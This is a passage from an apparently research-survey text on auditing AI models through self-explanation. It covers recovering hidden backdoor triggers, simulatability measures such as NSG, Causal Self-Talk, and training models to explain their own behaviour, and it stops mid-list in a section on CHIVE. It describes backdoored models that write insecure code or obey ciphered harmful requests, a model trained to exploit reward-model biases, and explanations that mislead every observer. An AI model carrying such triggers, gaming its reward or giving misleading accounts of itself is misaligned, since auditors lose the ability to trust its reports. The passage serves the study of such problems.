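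Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to the reversal curse, the tendency of language models trained on "A is B" not to learn "B is A". Training teaches a model to predict what comes next from what came before. The expense agent has learned to go from "Lisbon" to "approve", so it can use that association when a claim mentions Lisbon. The auditor's question starts from "approve without a receipt", and training hasn't taught the agent to go from there to "Lisbon". Language learners have a similar problem when they understand a foreign word on the page but can't recall it when speaking.

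In principle, the agent could answer the question using only the forward rule, by considering every possible feature of a claim and noting which ones would lead it to approve. But it would first have to think of Lisbon, which it fails to do. Editing an existing claim makes this step easier because the text already contains candidates for the model to change.

One remedy is to train the model on reversed examples, in which the response comes first and the model produces the prompt that led to it. Shen and colleagues report that, in experiments by Betley and colleagues, this helped two large models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, with simple triggers. Betley and colleagues tested this by showing the model a response, asking for a prompt that would produce it, and looking for the trigger in that prompt.

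### Training a model to name its trigger

Shen and colleagues asked for the trigger itself. They worked with smaller models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, that had hidden triggers for five kinds of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Reversed examples barely helped these models, so the researchers added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which each round had three steps:

1. Show the model a request without the trigger, explain what a trigger is, and ask it to reason about itself and propose one.
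2. Add the proposal to ten requests, send them to a saved copy of the model from before this stage, and count how often the bad behaviour appears.
3. Reward the model according to that count, with a bonus for short proposals, and keep the most successful proposals for use in later rounds.

This works without anyone knowing the real trigger, because the reward depends only on what a proposal does. To evaluate the result, Shen and colleagues took the best of the model's five proposals and divided the amount of text it shared with the real trigger by the amount that appeared in either. A score of 1 means an exact match. Before reinforcement learning, no model scored above 0.008. Afterwards, the scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. In four of the five cases the improvement came suddenly, after many rounds with almost no reward. A filter that searched incoming prompts for the recovered triggers then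 classified 89 to 100 percent of test prompts correctly.

Since the reward comes from rerunning a copy of the model, part of this success is trial and error, not recall. But trial and error alone can't explain it. In one test, the trigger was the arbitrary string "ILoveAppleJuice", which blind guessing would almost never produce, yet the model proposed it 13 times even in a version of the training that failed to reinforce it. The model had probably picked it up from the reversed examples, which required it to write out prompts that contained the trigger. Reinforcement learning failed without those examples.

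The auditor also has to know which bad behaviour to look for, or there is nothing to count in step 2. Other researchers have tried to get models to report the behaviour itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes fine-tuned models describe what they have learned. They applied it to nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher but refused the same requests in plain text. The reports revealed the missing refusals in seven of the nine models, but no report mentioned the cipher. Kutsyk and Zieliński likewise scored reports only on whether they named the behaviour. One of their models switched to French whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt, and a report that it sometimes answers in French counted as correct even if it didn't mention the marker.

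An auditor could perhaps combine the two approaches by getting the model to report a behaviour and then training it to find the trigger. That would depend on the first report being right, and it often isn't. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that 59 percent of the responses produced with Shenoy and colleagues' add-on described a distinctive behaviour that the model had not been trained to show, compared with 29 percent for Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method.

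### Checking a claim to have named every trigger

An engineer can check a forward answer, a single edit or a single named trigger by rerunning the agent. But "I approve claims without a receipt only when they mention Lisbon" also covers every claim that doesn't mention Lisbon. It would be false if the agent approved even one of those without a receipt, such as a claim from Madrid. However many the agent escalated, it might still approve the next one.

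When there are few possible inputs, an engineer can check them all. Eight runs cover every input to the original expense agent, and Mayne and colleagues checked every case in tasks with fewer than 2,000 each. Free text allows unlimited inputs, so no finite set of runs can confirm that a list of triggers is complete. An auditor can only put an upper bound on how common the remaining cases are. If a behaviour never appears in *n* independent runs on randomly chosen prompts, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that its rate on such prompts is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 runs without the behaviour, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. It applies only to the kind of prompt the auditor sampled, and ordinary prompts would almost never contain a string like "ILoveAppleJuice".

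Knowing exactly what a model learned in training doesn't reveal every input that would change its behaviour. One of the triggers in the experiments by Shen and colleagues was a character repeated ten times, and the model proposed the same character repeated five times. This lowered its score to about 0.55, even though the shorter version also triggered the behaviour. The model that wrote insecure code found many ordinary phrases that had the same effect as its trigger, but not the trigger it had learned.

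Lists of behaviours have the same problem. Shenoy and colleagues applied their add-on to a model trained to exploit 52 known biases in the system that scored its answers. Over 100 questions, the model's responses disclosed 16 of the biases, compared with 2 without the add-on, and never mentioned aiming for a high score. The researchers knew that 36 biases were missing only because they had the full list, which an auditor of an ordinary model would not have.

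A report that leaves out the condition that triggers a behaviour is hard to check because no set of runs can refute it. Suppose the report is that a model sometimes answers in French, and an auditor sends the model a thousand prompts and gets only English replies. The report may be false, or the prompts may all have lacked the trigger.

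## Checking an explanation by prediction and by intervention

Free-form explanations are harder to check than predicted actions or proposed edits. If the expense agent writes "I escalated this claim because it was over the limit", the engineer first has to work out what the sentence implies about other claims. Researchers test such explanations in two ways. In a prediction test, an observer reads the explanation and predicts what the agent will do with other inputs. In an intervention test, an engineer changes what the agent reports and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

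### Predicting a model with and without its explanation

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply the prediction test to language models' free-form explanations. They measured counterfactual simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on edited inputs. In one of their examples, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was factually correct but misled the reader about how the model would answer the second question.

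For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had a language model write related questions. People then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied, using common sense to fill the gaps, and the researchers dropped questions with no implied answer. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the implied answer, and generality is how varied those questions are. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached a precision of about 80 percent on questions with two possible answers. To check the method, the researchers made a model defend an answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83 to 38 percent. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to give explanations that people like might not make them easier to predict.

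A precision of 80 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would have predicted the model with no explanation. Later studies therefore ask the observer to predict twice. In notation close to that of Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the procedure is:

1. Give the model *M* an input *x*. Record its answer *y* = *M*(*x*) and its explanation *e*.
2. Give the model an edited input *x′* and record its answer *y′* = *M*(*x′*).
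3. Show an observer *P* the original input, the original answer and the edited input, and ask what the model will answer this time. The prediction is *ŷ*₁ = *P*(*x*, *y*, *x′*).
4. Ask again with the explanation added. The prediction is now *ŷ*₂ = *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x′*).
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs. If *A*₁ is the share of pairs where *ŷ*₁ = *y′*, and *A*₂ the share where *ŷ*₂ = *y′*, the gain from the explanations is *A*₂ − *A*₁.

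The observer can be a person or another language model. The observer sees the original answer both times, so revealing that answer doesn't raise the explanation's score.

Suppose the expense agent escalates the hotel bill (over the limit, with a receipt but no note) and explains, "The claim is over the limit and has no manager's note." The observer has to predict what the agent would do if the employee added a note, lowered the amount or removed the receipt. Going by the explanation, the observer would correctly predict that the agent would approve the claim in the first two cases and escalate it in the third. If the agent had explained only that the claim was over the limit, which is also true, the observer would probably have predicted wrongly that adding a note would make no difference.

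### Normalized Simulatability Gain

A gain of five points means more when the observer was already right 90 percent of the time than when there was plenty of room to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible. They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain:

NSG = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) / (1 − *A*₁)

An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they made no difference overall, and a negative value means they made predictions worse.

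Suppose an observer predicts a language model's decisions on 200 edited expense claims and gets 140 right without explanations and 158 with them. Then *A*₁ is 0.70, *A*₂ is 0.79, and the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. The explanations removed 30 percent of the observer's errors. If the observer gets 180 right without explanations and 186 with them, the gain is only 0.03, but the NSG is again 0.03/0.10 = 0.30.

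A high starting accuracy also makes the score noisier. If four of the correct predictions made with explanations had been wrong, the NSG would have dropped from 0.30 to 0.23 in the first case and to 0.10 in the second. The score is also a net figure. An auditor would want to know whether the explanations corrected 18 predictions and spoiled none, or corrected 30 and spoiled 12, but both would raise the number of correct predictions from 140 to 158 and give the same score.

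### How much explanations helped

Mayne also led the earlier study in which models were very poor at finding minimal edits to their own inputs, but the newer results are more favourable to self-explanations. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets. In six, the model reads a short description of a person and makes a yes/no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. In the seventh, Moral Machines, the model chooses whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit.

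For the six datasets about people, the researchers paired each record with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two facts, instead of writing edits. This avoids unrealistic cases, such as an executive on an entry-level salary, which can arise when a program changes one fact at a time. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset and averaged the results over five language models acting as observers. The table shows six of the 18 models.

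| Model explaining itself | Correct predictions without explanation | Correct predictions with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations helped for all 18 models, and these two Qwen and Gemma models had the lowest and highest results, at 11.0 and 36.5 percent. Very small models explained themselves worst. Beyond a modest size, there was no clear relationship between a model's capability and how much its explanations helped, so the leading models of late 2026 won't necessarily do much better.

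Part of the remaining error arises because models answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible NSG for two models by imagining an observer who always predicts the model's most common answer. This maximum was 78 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Both models actually scored around 35 percent, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

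NSG also varied widely between datasets. The mean was 42.8 percent for predicting diabetes but 6.0 percent for Moral Machines, where some models' explanations made their answers harder to predict, and Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 percent. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

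Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in about 15 percent of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 6 to 9 percent for the larger commercial models. The name is a little too strong, since the definition doesn't require that the observers would have been right without the explanation. Even so, anyone who relies on explanations to supervise a model should expect some to mislead every reader.

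### General information in an explanation

An explanation can help an observer without revealing anything specific to the model. For example, it might list the facts that usually matter for heart disease, and this would help the observer predict the answers of almost any sensible model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell most for the GPT-5 models, from 35.9 to 31.7 percent, and least for the Gemma 3 models, from 35.0 to 33.2 percent. Across the five families, another model's explanation gave 88 to 95 percent of the benefit of the model's own.

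The remaining difference was statistically significant for every family. In one striking case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised that the employee had joined recently, while Sonnet cited low salary, junior position, age and education. In the paired record, the employee had been there longer and had more education. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly when given its own explanation, but incorrectly when given Sonnet's.

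Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have privileged access to themselves. The comparison shows that explanations carry some information specific to the model that wrote them. But the other model had no record of the first one's behavior, as in the comparison by Naphade and colleagues, and an outsider with such a record might have supplied the same information.

Hong and Roth found a similar pattern in a reading task. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. The observer, GPT-5 mini, saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other. Reading Llama's step-by-step reasoning raised the observer's accuracy by 24.0 percentage points when it predicted Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models'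 answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore carried over to models that hadn't written the reasoning.

### The form of the explanation

Hong and Roth also compared models' own explanations with feature attributions. An attribution method changes parts of the input, measures how much the output changes, and ranks the parts by influence. The researchers turned the rankings into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the evidence. The table gives the range of gains for the three models.

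| What the observer read | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| An explanation the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

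Quoting an influential sentence in a fixed template helped several times as much as giving a short explanation in the model's own words. When a language model reworded the evidence, the result was more fluent but much less useful. Readers may prefer the fluent version, which is another reason not to judge explanations by how well they read.

The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may be specific to questions about a passage, where the reasoning goes through the evidence. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found no such advantage on general-knowledge questions. With the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues even found that the explanations written for users helped more than the raw reasoning, which was about five times as long. The best form of explanation for one task may therefore not be the best for another.

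### Observers who bring their own errors

How much an explanation helps depends on what the observer would have predicted without it. In the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, some observers expected models to change their answers too often. When a model had kept its answer, observers without explanations wrongly predicted a different one 17 to 39 percent of the time. Explanations lowered this to between 12 and 20 percent, so part of their benefit came from correcting the observers' bias.

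The two strongest observers, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained about 5 points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 to 12. The normalised gain (NSG), calculated from the average accuracies, also differs, at about 23 to 24 percent for the two stronger observers and 33 to 36 percent for the rest. A score from weak observers may therefore overstate how much a capable auditor would learn.

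In Hong and Roth's study of general-knowledge questions, observers had the opposite habit and often assumed that the model would repeat its original answer. Explanations helped most when that answer had been wrong. In those cases, on follow-up questions written by language models, GPT-4's explanations made observers predict the original answer 20 to 30 percentage points less often. Averaged over all conditions, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language-model observer by about 30 points and that of a stronger one by about 15.

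Explanations helped people much less. Twenty-eight participants predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4 percent of the time without explanations and 63.4 percent with them. The difference is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants dropped a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail in the explanation that turned out not to determine the model's answer. For someone supervising an agent, an explanation that greatly increases confidence but barely improves accuracy is worse than no explanation.

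The language-model observer agreed with the participants on only about 60 percent of the yes/no predictions, which is not much better than chance. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the people in their study judged what an explanation implied rather than predicting what a model would do. A good result with a language-model observer is therefore weak evidence that people can use the explanation.

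Language-model observers can also do the task themselves and largely ignore the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied this with programs that classify text, for example by guessing someone's profession from a biography. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, and an observer that always gave the correct label would match it 50 percent of the time. On several datasets, observers given only the task and the class names matched the classifier more than 70 percent of the time, so they shared at least 40 percent of its mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

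Earlier researchers had replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" to force observers to use the explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the labels mean. They tested an "explanation" that only revealed which label stood for "surgeon", and it scored higher than every real explanation method they compared it with. They recommend including such a baseline, using several observers, and testing more cases where the model makes mistakes. Their observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger observers may make better use of explanations.

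Some researchers warn the observer not to solve the task. The prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a reminder that the model makes mistakes, so predicting the correct answer won't work. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which also uses NSG, includes an instruction to predict the model's behaviour rather than answer the question. Such warnings may not be enough, since agreement with the classifier generally fell when Poché and colleagues explicitly told observers to simulate it.

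### Edits that make an explanation look good or bad

The choice of edited inputs matters as much as the choice of observer. If an edit is trivial, the observer can predict the answer without the explanation, but if it is too large, the explanation may no longer apply. Mayne and colleagues found that the NSG for Qwen 3 32B fell steadily as they allowed the paired records to differ in more facts. They also cite an example from Chen and colleagues, in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

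To test how much the kind of edit matters, Hong and Roth compared questions written by language models with more controlled edits. The controlled edits replaced a key term with a synonym or a broader term, changed words such as "all" to "some", added a relevant fact, or reversed an assumption in the question. Participants gained 2 to 6 points from explanations on the controlled edits, but almost nothing on the questions written by language models. Added facts already made the answer easier for the stronger language-model observer to predict, so explanations had little room to improve its predictions.

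Results are less favourable for behaviour from real conversations than for the tables of patients and employees. *Would this change your answer?* describes a program that searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The model misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 runs. When the investigators renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had misled it.

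On cases like this, models' explanations did not help any of five observers predict which edits would change the behaviour, unless the models had been specially trained. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that its results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the mix of tasks was different. This is plausible, because a model asked about heart disease can list obvious factors such as chest pain and age, but a model that has misread some code probably can't identify the parameter names as the cause. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help either. An observer who had seen only the conversation predicted the effects of edits at least as well as one who could also use the tools.

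A good score on short inputs is only indirect evidence about long tasks that nobody can rerun. It also doesn't rule out a hidden exception. An expense agent with the Lisbon trigger could get an NSG of 1 if it explained its other decisions perfectly and none of the edited claims mentioned Lisbon. Mayne and colleagues note that their measure describes the average case and that their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. An auditor who suspects a particular exception has to include edits that would trigger it.

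### Why a report can be accurate and unused

Even perfect predictions would not show that an agent's reports affect its decisions. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. A report has correlational faithfulness if the agent's behaviour fits it, and causal faithfulness if changing the report makes the agent behave in line with the new version. An engineer could test causal faithfulness by changing the expense agent's report from "no receipt" to "receipt attached" and checking whether the agent now approves the claim.

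Roy and colleagues worked with a reinforcement-learning agent that keeps a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. If *x*ₜ is what the agent observes at step *t* and *m*ₜ is its memory, then

*m*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ₊₁, *m*ₜ),

where *f* is a learned function. Another learned function turns the memory into the policy at that step, πₜ = *h*(*m*ₜ).

A common way to get a readable report from such an agent is to train a decoder, a small network that translates the memory into a message *z*ₜ such as "The gavagai is in the blue room." The decoder learns from examples labeled with the correct message. If it succeeds, the memory must contain enough information to work out the location, but the agent might not use that information. Similarly, a decoder might accurately report which city an expense claim came from even if the city never affects the decision. A message from an ordinary decoder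 can't be causally faithful, because it isn't fed back to the part of the agent that chooses actions.

The obvious remedy is to feed the message back to the agent as an extra input:

*m*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ₊₁, *z*ₜ, *m*ₜ).

This creates a path from the message to the behaviour, but the agent doesn't need to use it. The decoder produced *z*ₜ from *m*ₜ, so the agent already has all the information in the message. Similarly, a clerk who writes "no receipt" on a note while holding the claim doesn't need to read the note.

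### Causal Self-Talk

Causal Self-Talk makes the message necessary by taking away what the agent remembers. During training, the program keeps the current message but replaces the current memory with one from an earlier step *s*:

*m̃*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ₊₁, *z*ₜ, *m*ₛ).

The agent now knows only what it knew at step *s*, what it currently observes, and what the message contains. If it learned a duck's location after step *s*, it can recover that location only from the message. Training therefore encourages it both to put useful information in its messages and to act on them.

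Roy and colleagues tried three versions, which differ in what the agent should achieve after its memory is gone:

- **CST-RL** uses reinforcement learning. The program resets the memory while the agent is acting, with a 3 percent chance at each step. The agent carries on with the old memory and the current message, and learns from the rewards it then collects.
- **CST-MR** uses memory reconstruction. Working from recordings, the program trains the agent to rebuild the memory it would have had without the reset, by reducing the squared distance ‖*m̃*ₜ₊₁ − *m*ₜ₊₁‖².
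- **CST-PD** uses policy distillation. Also working from recordings, the program trains the agent to choose actions with the same probabilities as it would have without the reset. It adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities over the following steps.

CST-MR and CST-PD don't require the agent to act with a damaged memory in its environment, which could matter for a robot.

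### Finding the right duck

The researchers tested the method in a simulated house with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains an identical-looking duck with one of four made-up names: dax, gavagai, kleeg or plork. The agent starts in the central room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai." It can learn a duck's name only by entering its room and facing it. Touching any duck ends the trial, and the agent earns a reward if it is the right one. Between trials, there is a 10 percent chance that the program shuffles the names. To do well, the agent has to remember which duck is where and notice when this has changed.

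In one version, the agent's message gave a room for each of the four names. In another, it was a sentence giving the location of the duck the agent had to find. The researchers trained both kinds of message to match the ducks' true locations.

They measured correlational faithfulness by how strongly the message pointed to the room the agent visited next. For causal faithfulness, they started each trial by inserting a message that gave a random room as the wanted duck's location, then recorded whether the agent went there. An agent that ignored the message would pick that room about a quarter of the time.

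Messages from all the agents were about equally useful for predicting where the agent would go. The agents differed when the researchers changed the messages. Changing the ordinary decoder's messages had no effect on behaviour, as expected. Feeding its output back to the agent raised causal faithfulness only slightly above chance. With messages about all four ducks, all three versions of Causal Self-Talk raised faithfulness substantially. With sentences, CST-RL worked best and CST-PD had a moderate effect, while CST-MR either disrupted the agent's learning or failed to make it follow the sentences.

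This clearly shows that an accurate report need not influence behaviour. Someone who had tested the ordinary decoder only by prediction would have found its messages about as good as those from Causal Self-Talk.

Roy and colleagues also used the messages to guide the agents. They shuffled the ducks before every trial, so remembering earlier locations didn't help, and then inserted a message with the correct location. Agents trained with Causal Self-Talk could use it to earn more reward. An engineer could use the same channel to correct an agent's mistaken belief, but anyone else with access could insert a false one.

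### What resetting the memory leaves open

In all the experiments, the researchers reset the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode. This simplified the method, but they also had to reset the memory whenever they inserted a message. The results therefore show that an agent follows its message when it has almost no other information to act on. They don't show that the message guides the agent when its memory is intact, as it normally is. If the two disagreed, the agent might well follow its memory.

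Resetting to the start also requires the message to contain everything the agent needs. A short message can do this when all that matters is the location of four ducks, but it can't replace the whole memory of an agent in the middle of a complicated task. Roy and colleagues suggest, but did not test, resetting to more recent memories so that the agent learns to combine a message with what it already knows.

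The success of CST-RL may also depend on the task. An agent needs to send a truthful message about the ducks to earn reward, so training for reward also encourages honesty. In other tasks, the message that earns the most reward might not be the one that most accurately describes the agent's beliefs. CST-PD avoids some of this problem because it trains the agent to reproduce its existing behaviour, although it had less effect on the agents that wrote sentences.

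Finally, these messages describe what an agent believes about its surroundings, but a full answer to "Why did you do that?" would often also include its goals and plans. Roy and colleagues think the method could extend to these, given suitable training data. That data would be much harder to get, because a simulator records where a duck is but not what a trained agent is trying to achieve.

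## Training a language model to explain its own behaviour

Language models' accounts of what influenced them are often wrong, but anyone who can rerun a model can check whether part of a prompt influenced its answer by removing that part. Several groups have used the results of such reruns as training data, aiming for a model that can predict how an edit to the prompt would have changed its answer without being rerun on the edited prompt.

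### The basic recipe

The usual method has four steps:

1. Choose a cue, a part of the input that may influence the answer. A common choice is a line such as "Hint: A" at the end of a multiple-choice question.
2. Run the model on the question with the cue and again without it, and record both answers.
3. Write a question about the cue and the correct reply. If the model picked A with the hint and B without it, the question is how its answer would change if the hint were removed, and the reply is that it would change to B.
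4. Fine-tune the model on many such pairs, then test it on cases it did not see in training.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied this method to Qwen3-8B, using exam questions that included a hint. The model scored a point only if it correctly stated both whether removing the hint would change its answer and what its answer would then be. Before training, it scored 8.9 percent. It predicted a change in only 8.6 percent of cases, although removing the hint changed its answer in about half of them. After training, it scored 83.4 percent.

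### Why the labels go out of date

The correct replies in step 3 describe the model as it was before training. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it may also change how the model answers ordinary questions. Suppose that, before training, the language model at the expense desk approves a hotel bill with a manager's note and escalates the same bill without one. The correct reply used in training is that removing the note would change the decision to "escalate". If the trained model approves the bill either way, that reply is now false, and a model that has learned to repeat it will mislead anyone who asks.

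Li and colleagues avoided the problem by having a trained copy of the model explain the original. They acknowledge that this isn't strictly self-explanation. The method suits a company that keeps the original in use and questions the copy, but not one that wants the model in use to explain its own behaviour.

Drift can also make training look more successful than it was. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention an inserted word or a user's opinion in their explanations only if it had changed their decision. They used the original model to label which insertions changed its decision, and did not update the labels during training. They warn that some of the improvement may have come from the model's decisions moving towards the old labels rather than from better explanations.

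### Holding the behaviour in place

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, added a penalty for changes in behaviour. Their training minimises

*L* = E[−log *p*(*e* | *q*)] + λ E[KL(*p*₀(*y* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*y* | *x*))],

where *p* stands for the current model's probabilities, *p*₀ for the original model's, and E for an average over training examples. The first term falls as the model gives a higher probability to the recorded explanation *e* when asked question *q*. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the model's answers *y* to ordinary inputs *x* have moved from the original model's answers. The number λ sets how much this movement counts. In the main experiments it was 1.

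The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each of three tasks:

- In the hint task, the model answers exam questions that include a suggested answer, and explains how its answer would change without the suggestion.
- In the judgement task, it reads stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The cue is an opening instruction that affects whether the story reads as the user's own or as somebody else's, since a model that flatters users may judge their own stories more kindly.
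- In the refusal task, it receives harmless and harmful requests along with a description of the user, such as a certified sex-education teacher. It explains whether it would still refuse or comply without the description.

After training, Guo and colleagues compared the model's explanations for held-out cases with two sets of answers. One set came from the original model's behaviour, which had also supplied the training labels. The other came from rerunning the trained model with and without the cue. In the hint task, the explanations matched the trained model's behaviour about 88 percent of the time and the original model's about 79 percent. Where the two sets differed, the explanations matched the trained model's behaviour 79 percent of the time in the hint task, 82 percent in the judgement task and 63 percent in the refusal task. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling.

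The result is less surprising given that the model had never seen the old labels for these held-out cases. To match them, it would have had to work out what it used to do, even though its weights now produce different behaviour. If it answers by partly simulating its own decision, as Binder and colleagues suggested for simpler predictions, its explanations should follow its current behaviour. The result is still valuable because training on old labels could easily have taught the model a fixed description of its earlier behaviour.

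Another possibility is that the model's behaviour had drifted into something simpler to describe. To test this, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the drifted model. The copy was right about 79 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the drifted model explaining the same behaviour. The drifted model also predicted both outcomes well, so it was not just always predicting "no change". Four other models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, also explained their current behaviour better than their old behaviour in the hint task.

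When Guo and colleagues removed the penalty by setting λ to 0, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the current one. The model also drifted much further from its original behaviour. Late in training on the hint task, it gave the same answers as the original model both with and without the hint in about 54 percent of cases, compared with about 86 percent with the penalty. The penalty could be small, since any λ of about 0.005 or more was enough for the explanations to follow the current behaviour.

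### Patching the model's internal activity

Guo and colleagues also examined whether the model uses the same internal activity to answer and to explain. They used activation patching, in which a researcher copies some of a model's activations, the numbers it computes, from its run on one input into its run on another. Li and colleagues give the example of "Paris is the capital of", which a model completes with "France". A researcher replaces the activations for one word at one layer with those from "Rome is the capital of". If the model then writes "Italy", the copied activations carried information about the city.

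For the hint task, Guo and colleagues paired exam questions that had the same hint but on which the hint had different effects: removing it would change the model's answer to one question but not to the other. They copied activations from one question to the other at a single layer and word position, once while the model was answering and once while it was explaining. They measured the effect of each patch as

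(patched score − target score) / (source score − target score),

where the scores are the model's raw preferences for an output before it converts them into probabilities. The source is the run that supplies the activations and the target is the run that receives them. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it moved the output all the way to that of the source.

At positions where a patch changed the answer a lot, it also tended to change the explanation a lot. The correlation was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.527 in the one trained without it, and 0.20 in the original model. This is good evidence that training with the penalty led the model to base its explanation partly on the internal activity that produced the answer.

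The evidence is weaker for the answer the model would give without the hint, which the explanation has to state. In that test, the patches changed the answer and the explanation together only when Guo and colleagues copied activations from a question where the hint mattered to one where it didn't. Patches in the other direction showed no such link, and they have no explanation for the difference.

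### How accurate the labels need to be

Keeping the model's behaviour close to the original also keeps the training labels mostly correct, so either could be responsible for the effect. To test which mattered more, Guo and colleagues rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. The model learned to explain its current behaviour when at least 70 percent of the labels were correct, but its explanations failed altogether at 60 percent or below. The model had drifted equally far from the original in all the runs, so label accuracy mattered more than closeness to the original model.

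Another experiment used explanation labels taken entirely from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while keeping Qwen's behaviour close to that of the original Qwen. The two models' correct explanations agreed in only 53 percent of cases. Qwen nevertheless learned to explain its own behaviour better than it explained either the original Qwen or Llama, although its accuracy dropped from 88 to 69 percent. A developer could therefore reuse labels from a similar model, but the explanations would be considerably less accurate.

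Fifty-three percent is well below the apparent 70 percent threshold, probably because the researchers used a learning rate five times higher in the relabelling experiment. They raised it because even many wrong labels did little damage at their usual rate. The threshold is therefore not a general rule. Guo and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate made the model drift further from the original but widened the gap in favour of current behaviour, which counts against their account of when the effect appears.

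### When other training changes the model

Developers usually train a model on many things at once, so a useful explanation skill has to extend to behaviour learned in other training. Guo and colleagues tested this with nonsense exam questions, such as one about the "Lomar schema for cataloging pseudoalloy microphases". They trained a model to give particular answers to these questions, but taught it to explain only its answers to real questions. The model correctly explained the effect of a hint on its answers to 90.5 percent of the nonsense questions from training and 79.8 percent of new ones. A model without the nonsense training predicted this behaviour no better than chance.

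The researchers then mixed explanation training with more realistic material: ordinary chats, unusually warm replies that make a model more sycophantic, general web text, and blunt refusals. In all four mixtures, the model's explanations changed along with its behaviour. An engineer could use these explanations to check an updated model for side effects without collecting new labels. But each model had learned to answer questions about only one kind of cue, so the engineer would still have to know what to ask about.

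### CHIVE: finding causes in real conversations

In a hint test, researchers plant the cause themselves and know what effect to expect. The program described in *Would this change your answer?*, called CHIVE, has to find causes in real conversations, which it does in four steps:

1. Run the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second model, the investigator, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of them. The investigator also writes a yes/no question for detecting the behaviour in any single response.
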